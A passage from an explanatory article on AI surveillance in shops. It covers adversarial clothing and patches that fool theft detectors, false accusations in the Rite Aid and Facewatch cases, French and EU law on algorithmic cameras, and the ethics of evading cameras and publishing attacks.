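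The radio-tag lanes are for clothes and other soft goods, which are hard to track by camera because they fold and stretch. Antennas read a tag on each product as the customer leaves, and the gate closes if the lane detects an unpaid item. The lanes have other weaknesses, but a printed pattern designed to fool a product detector has no effect on them because they don't use the product's appearance.

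Amazon's figures on theft are as hard to assess as Iceland's. It reports that average losses from theft were below 1% between June 2024 and May 2025 in shops that "complied with operational requirements". It doesn't say what the percentage is a share of, how many shops it left out or how it separated theft from other losses. Amazon also reports that theft fell by 83% at a university in San Diego, but doesn't give the starting level. Entry gates could explain part of such a fall, since they keep out anyone without a means of payment and link everyone else to a card.

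Some shops with the system have no staff between 9 pm and 7 am. The scales, tags and gates matter more during those hours because no employee is there to notice odd clothing or a strange sticker.

### Adversarial theft and ordinary theft

None of the physical experiments described so far was a real theft. The accounts of Iceland's system and Just Walk Out mention no thefts using adversarial examples either, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. A company has little reason to publicize a successful attack, and may not know about one.

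In a shop with only cameras, a product hidden by a patch would look like any other missing stock. To identify the cause, investigators would need the video, the model's output and preferably the patch itself. They could then run the model again with an ordinary sticker in the same place. If it still missed the product, the patch's pattern probably wasn't the cause. If the shop also had scales, the mismatch between the scales and the cameras would show when the product left the shelf and which recording to check.

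Ordinary theft, by contrast, is well documented. The UK recorded about half a million shoplifting incidents in a year, and SAI's list of behaviours to detect includes hiding products, leaving without paying, scanning only some of the goods and clearing shelves. None of these methods requires access to a model or a specially designed pattern.

Ordinary shoplifting methods also usually work. If shops catch shoplifters in only about 2% of cases, as the estimate cited by Yao and colleagues suggests, a perfect adversarial attack would raise a thief's chance of escaping only from about 98% to 100%, and it would take preparation. The incentive would grow if detection became much better. In a shop that stopped 80% of thefts, fooling the model could raise the chance of success from 20% to nearly 100%, unless a scale, gate or employee still caught the thief.

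## False accusations, privacy and the dispute over evasion

Shop surveillance can harm innocent customers even when nobody tries to fool it. The best-documented example is Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain whose staff accused, searched and ejected people after facial recognition software matched them to the wrong photographs. Cases like this help explain why some people want to hide from cameras. But clothing that hides a protester from a person detector can also hide a thief, and people disagree about whether this makes designing or wearing such clothing wrong.

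### Rite Aid's watchlist

Facial recognition software in shops converts each visitor's face into a string of numbers and compares it with the strings for faces on a watchlist. It alerts staff when two are similar enough, whether or not the visitor is stealing.

Rite Aid used such software in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. According to a court complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), the company trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and put at least tens of thousands of people on its list. Many of the photographs were of poor quality, and some came from blurry store camera footage or employees' phones. Alerts went to staff phones, usually without the software's confidence score, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from a weak one. Rite Aid told employees to approach most people on the list, ask them to leave and call the police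 if they refused.

Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system raised more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the one that had listed the person. In one five-day period, a single entry triggered over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores across the country. Another entry, which staff in the Bronx had added, triggered more than 1,000 alerts between May and July 2020, nearly all of them around Los Angeles. Staff recorded the outcome of fewer than 3% of those alerts, and every outcome they recorded was a bad match.

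Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, they called the police and asked a Black woman to leave, although the photograph on the list showed what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Alerts generally included both pictures, so staff should have caught the error by comparing them carefully. Human review offers little protection if reviewers aren't trained to question the software's matches.

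About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. A store in those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the system. Shoppers there would have faced more false accusations even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone. It was probably less accurate for some groups, because alerts were more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group.

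Under the settlement announced by the FTC, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years and must delete the photographs and any algorithms developed from them. If it uses a biometric security system again, it must post clear notices, tell people when it adds them to a database or acts against them because of an alert, investigate complaints, and answer them in writing. According to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*, the company disagreed with the allegations, and because the case settled, no court tested them.

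### Larger lists, more false matches

Rite Aid's distant alerts illustrate a general problem with large watchlists. If false matches are rare and equally likely in every comparison, then:

false alerts per day = visitors per day × faces on the list × chance of a false match per comparison

Suppose a shop has 1,000 visitors a day and a list of 500 local suspects, and one comparison in a million gives a false match. The shop gets a false alert every two days. If it switches to a shared list of 20,000 people, it gets 20 a day. The number of correct alerts rises much less, because most people on the shared list live too far away to visit. This calculation understates the harm one bad photograph can do, since Rite Aid's worst watchlist entries each caused hundreds of alerts.

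Grocery Outlet, a US discount chain, has watchlist software called SAFR Guard in several shops around San Francisco. An interviewee told KQED (2026) that the software builds a database of "subjects of interest" across the retailers that use it. If each shop compares its visitors with the whole database, its false alerts will increase as more retailers join. A mistake in one shop could also cause others to flag the same customer.

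Shoppers may not know that the software is there. Mission Local (2026) found signs in four San Francisco shops, but two of the signs had transparent backgrounds that made them hard to read. A defender of the software told Mission Local that it was "targeted deployment", not mass surveillance. The watchlist may well be targeted, but the software has to scan everyone who enters to find the people on it. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Some Grocery Outlet stores are using facial recognition* (2026), Californians can request their biometric data and sometimes have it deleted. That right is of little use to people who don't know that a shop has listed them.

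### Accusations that better software wouldn't prevent

SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes two British cases that involved no known software error. At a Sainsbury's supermarket in London, three employees approached a customer, took his shopping and told him to leave. The supermarket and its supplier, Facewatch, said the facial recognition alert was about someone else and staff had approached the wrong man. He sent Facewatch his passport and a photograph of his face to establish that he wasn't on its list.

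In the other case, the discount chain B&M told a 66-year-old customer in Cardiff in April 2025 that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods. Security video confirmed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats on the visit in question. Facewatch again blamed human error. If an innocent person is on the watchlist, better matching makes staff more likely to stop them. A supplier's accuracy figures don't cover this kind of mistake or the one at Sainsbury's.

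Facial recognition is spreading quickly anyway. Sainsbury's planned to expand it from about 55 shops to as many as 200 by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). The supermarket says that 90% of the people its system identified did not return. This is weak evidence that theft fell, because an innocent customer who stays away after a false accusation counts as a success, and so might a thief who returns with their face covered. Other thieves may steal elsewhere.

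Tesco, a larger British supermarket chain, plans instead to use "non-live" facial recognition in 3,000 shops, which searches recorded video after an incident. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised the plan in a notice about a *Daily Mail* story. Searching afterwards gives staff more time to check a match before acting, but a shirt that fools the person detector during a visit may not prevent a later search from matching the wearer's face.

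### The French dispute over Veesion

Software that detects suspicious gestures doesn't need a watchlist. Veesion, a French company founded in 2018, sells such software to shops. When France's data protection authority, the CNIL, held a consultation on "augmented" cameras, Veesion (2022) described its product as a decision aid that analyses gestures, not faces.

The CNIL objects to the software regardless of its accuracy. In a July 2022 position paper, it argued that automatic analysis changes the nature of a camera and isn't just a technical upgrade. France's internal security code lets shops install cameras, but the CNIL concluded that adding such analysis to cameras covered by the code requires a specific law. Euronews (2026) calls the technology a legal "grey area" but reports the CNIL's view that commercial use is prohibited until such a law exists.

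The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, took a similar view of the code in January 2026. It ruled that the city of Nice could not use algorithms to analyse video from cameras at school entrances, because the code does not authorise systematic automatic analysis. The case did not involve Veesion or shops, but shop cameras fall under the same code, so the reasoning probably applies to them too.

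The member of parliament Paul Midy (2026) reported that 2,000 to 3,000 shops already used the software, even though it was "not fully authorised". His report concerned a bill *visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants grâce à l’usage d’outils numériques* (to protect shopkeepers better through digital tools). The Socialist member Hervé Saulignac objected that the bill's real purpose was to legalise an irregular practice.

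In February 2026, the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, passed an amended version of the bill at first reading. The bill would allow a trial until the end of 2027 in shops particularly exposed to theft or assault. The software could be used only to detect listed events in real time to prevent theft. The vote did not make the bill law, so it did not by itself authorise any shop to use the software.

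France also adopted a broader security law, known as RIPOST, in 2026. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net describes it in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) as a large expansion of police surveillance, including algorithmic video surveillance. Permission for the police to use such surveillance would not by itself allow shopkeepers to use it.

A law for shops could also face a constitutional challenge. In 2023, the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld a trial of algorithmic cameras at large events such as the Olympics. According to Midy's report, the Council relied on several safeguards, including that the trial covered serious threats to public order and excluded risks to property. A trial in shops would lack that safeguard because shoplifting is a risk to property. Midy argues that shops are different because people can choose not to enter them.

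The committee's version of the bill also banned suppliers from using the collected images as training data. That would protect shoppers' privacy and prevent some data poisoning, but it would probably rule out retraining a detector on the shop's own footage, which Yao and colleagues found useful.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act bans live facial recognition in publicly accessible places only when it is used for law enforcement, with some exceptions, so a shop that runs its own watchlist is generally outside the ban. But the Act classes systems that identify people at a distance as high-risk, so they must meet requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

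The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may be a bigger obstacle to watchlists. It prohibits using biometric data to identify individuals unless an exception applies.

The AI Act's high-risk list has no separate category for software that detects gestures without identifying anyone, but it includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. A supplier that claims its software detects an intention to steal might therefore fall into that category. A supplier whose software reports only that a hand moved from a shelf to a pocket has a stronger case for being outside it, since the Act's preamble generally excludes the mere detection of gestures. The same model could therefore face different rules depending on its stated purpose. Shops that complied with the Act would still need the specific law that the CNIL requires, and the Act doesn't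 apply to shops in the UK or the US.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to have protection against adversarial examples where appropriate. A supplier of watchlist software may therefore have to make it resist evasion by thieves and by customers who object to being scanned.

### Consent, secrecy and public testing

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argues that defences against adversarial attacks are not politically neutral, because the attacks can serve socially desirable ends and the defences can help to suppress dissent or block outside investigation. In a shop, this argument favours defences that check the goods. A shelf scale can detect that a bottle is missing without defeating clothing that someone wears to avoid being tracked by software.

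Defenders of evasion often start from consent. Rachele Didero, who founded the Italian adversarial clothing company Cap_able, points out in Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* that people can refuse cookies on a website but can't opt out of a camera. Midy answers that a customer who has read a notice at the door can shop elsewhere. *Walking through a store aisle does not mean I have consented* (Baqué, 2025) takes its title from a CNIL official's reply in an interview. The official has the better argument about consent, because customers have little choice if every supermarket nearby uses the same software. Midy also considered a right to object impractical and proposed only a right to information.

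Still, surveillance can be lawful without consent. The GDPR allows some processing of personal data if an organisation has a legitimate interest that people's rights don't override, and preventing theft can be one. Clothing is also a poor way to refuse surveillance, because cameras can still recognise people in Cap_able's clothes when only the face is in the frame, according to Cone Magazine.

The secrecy around these systems is a stronger argument. Weckert's shirt is a protest against the police's behaviour-detecting cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a square in Berlin. He objects that the manufacturer's name is secret and that outsiders can't test the system. Independent tests would help the public judge whether such a system works, and Rite Aid's failure to test its software shows that operators can't always be trusted to check.

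Tests of the shirt didn't involve the Berlin system, and they measured how often a detector misses people rather than how often it raises false accusations. A detector could find every person in a patterned shirt and still mistake a hug for a fight.

Correct detections can also cause harm. Weckert told 404 Media that software able to detect someone lying on the ground could send police to homeless people. That harm would come from the response, which accuracy tests don't measure, so the public would also need to know what happens after an alert.

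In *POTs*, Kulynych, Overdorf and colleagues (2020) make a broader case for protective optimization technologies, tools that people affected by a system can use from outside to correct, shift or expose its harms without the operator's cooperation. Their examples are credit scoring and traffic caused by navigation apps, not theft detection. The idea fits Weckert's demonstration, which publicly exposes a weakness. It fits a shopper hiding from a detector less well, because only that shopper avoids the harm while everyone else in the shop remains under observation. Those other customers may be worse off if retailers respond with more cameras or stricter alerts.

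Police cameras in Berlin also differ from a shop's because people may have to cross a public square and the police can use force. This makes the case for evading them stronger than the case for evading a supermarket's cameras, especially where shoppers can easily go to another supermarket.

### Losses, safety and thieves

Retailers answer that they bear the cost of theft. A Grocery Outlet owner in Washington state told Grocery Dive that thieves steal "personally" from the owner's family and team. Midy told the French committee that theft can reach 4% of a shopkeeper's sales, while profit margins average 2%. The first figure is a bad case and the second is an average, so they show why a badly affected shop might close, but not that theft typically wipes out a shop's profit.

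National totals are harder to trust. Veesion put shoplifting losses in France at €5 billion a year, while members of the committee cited about 42,000 recorded cases. That works out to about €119,000 per case, which is far too high for shoplifting. Either nearly all thefts must go unrecorded, or the €5 billion includes other losses, or both.

The savings at individual shops are more modest. A Paris pharmacist told Euronews that the software cost €200 a month and saved an estimated €4,000 a year, or about €1,600 after the subscription, not counting the wages of a guard the pharmacist avoided hiring. A supermarket owner reported that annual losses of almost €60,000 had fallen by roughly half. These are the shopkeepers' own estimates, with no comparison shops, but savings of that size would matter to a small business.

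There is less evidence on staff safety. An alert could warn an employee about someone who has been violent before, and Rite Aid marked some entries for that purpose. But an alert could also send an employee into a confrontation. Midy said most shopkeepers respond to an alert by making sure the customer pays, while Jean-François Coulomme, an opponent of the bill, argued that alerts would put shopkeepers at more risk. Neither cited a measurement. Midy also dropped the protection of people as a stated purpose of the bill because it raised too many questions, so preventing theft would have to justify the French trial.

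Retailers are right that thieves could use the same clothing, since a pattern works the same way whoever wears it. Better detectors would give both thieves and honest people who want privacy more reason to wear it.

### Hiding and stealing

Shoppers who object to surveillance may be justified in wearing a patterned shirt to evade a store's cameras, and they have stolen nothing if they pay for their shopping. Their objection doesn't justify hiding a bottle and leaving without paying, which is theft with or without the shirt.

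English law makes a similar distinction. Wearing unusual clothing is not theft, which requires dishonestly taking someone else's property with the intention of permanently depriving them of it, but using a patch on a product to pay less may be. In 1983, Britain's highest court upheld theft convictions for swapping price labels, and a patch that makes a smart cart identify wine as milk has much the same purpose. Carrying an item for use in a theft can also be an offence before the person takes anything.

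Unmanned stores blur the line between privacy and theft because the same cameras watch customers and bill them. In a shop with a till, a customer the detector misses can still pay. In an unmanned store, clothing worn for privacy might stop the system from charging the person wearing it. That person isn't being dishonest if they don't realise this, but leaving is much harder to defend if they know they haven't paid.

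Even where it is legal to wear a shirt with an adversarial pattern, shops can usually ask the wearer to leave their private property, as long as they don't discriminate unlawfully. But if staff treated the shirt as evidence of theft, they would create another source of false accusations.

London police fined a man in 2019 after he covered his face near facial recognition cameras in a public place, according to Cone Magazine. The case shows that trying to avoid a camera can attract more attention than walking past it. The fine was for disturbing public order, so covering his face may not itself have been illegal.

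### What researchers may test and publish

Researchers can study most of these attacks without involving the public by using their own cameras, a mock shop and volunteers, as several of the studies described earlier did. A secret test in a working shop would film bystanders and could lead staff to accuse someone. It could also leave goods unpaid for. The shop's permission would solve only part of this, because other customers haven't agreed to take part.

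In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) criticise physical tests of adversarial attacks for being minimal and giving few details about the people involved. The criticism is still fair. Zhu and colleagues tested their clothing on five volunteers, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested theirs on two actors. With so few people, researchers can't tell whether clothing works equally well on different bodies, or whether a defence makes the detector worse at finding some groups of shoppers.

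It is harder to say whether people should publish adversarial patterns and the software for making them. Weckert trained the shirt's pattern with software that Hu and colleagues had published under an open licence. That software let an outsider show the public a real weakness, but it could also help shoplifters. Keeping only the pattern secret would not stop them, because they could make a new one with the software.

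But if researchers kept everything secret, shops would buy detectors without knowing their weaknesses, and tests like the comparison of nine defences would become much harder. A reasonable compromise is to publish the threat model, controls, failures, success rates and any defences that work, and to share ready-to-use patterns only with researchers who need them to check the results. It's less clear whether researchers should withhold code. The case for withholding it is stronger when the attack targets a particular shop's system than when it targets an old public model.

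Security researchers often warn a supplier before they publish, so it can fix the problem. Nobody has a reliable fix for adversarial clothing, but a warning could still give a shop time to add a scale or a check at the till.

### What retailers could disclose

The Rite Aid settlement is a useful starting point for disclosure rules. Such rules could require a shop to post a readable notice, tell people when it puts them on a list, and let them challenge the entry without handing over more biometric data. They could also require the shop to name the supplier, explain how long it keeps the data and state whether other shops can use it.

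Regulators would need figures on errors too. The French committee's version of the bill required a register of alerts, which is useful only if staff record what happened after each alert. At Rite Aid, staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. Suppose a shop has 1,000 alerts, staff record outcomes for 333, and 100 of those are false. If all the unrecorded alerts were correct, 10% of alerts would be false. If they were all false, the figure would be 77%, but a retailer that reported only the 100 known errors could still make the system look acceptable.

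The figures should cover wrongful accusations caused by staff as well as false matches, since the customer suffers the same harm either way. They should come from the shop's own cameras and customers, because a supplier's test may use better pictures or a smaller list. In its contract, one of Rite Aid's suppliers disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Regulators could also require independent tests with adversarial patches and ordinary stickers where a shop relies on cameras for billing or security.

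Retailers may worry that disclosure would help thieves. Publishing alert thresholds or the locations of blind spots could help them, but a regulator could keep those details confidential. Publishing the number of innocent people staff stopped last year would help thieves very little.
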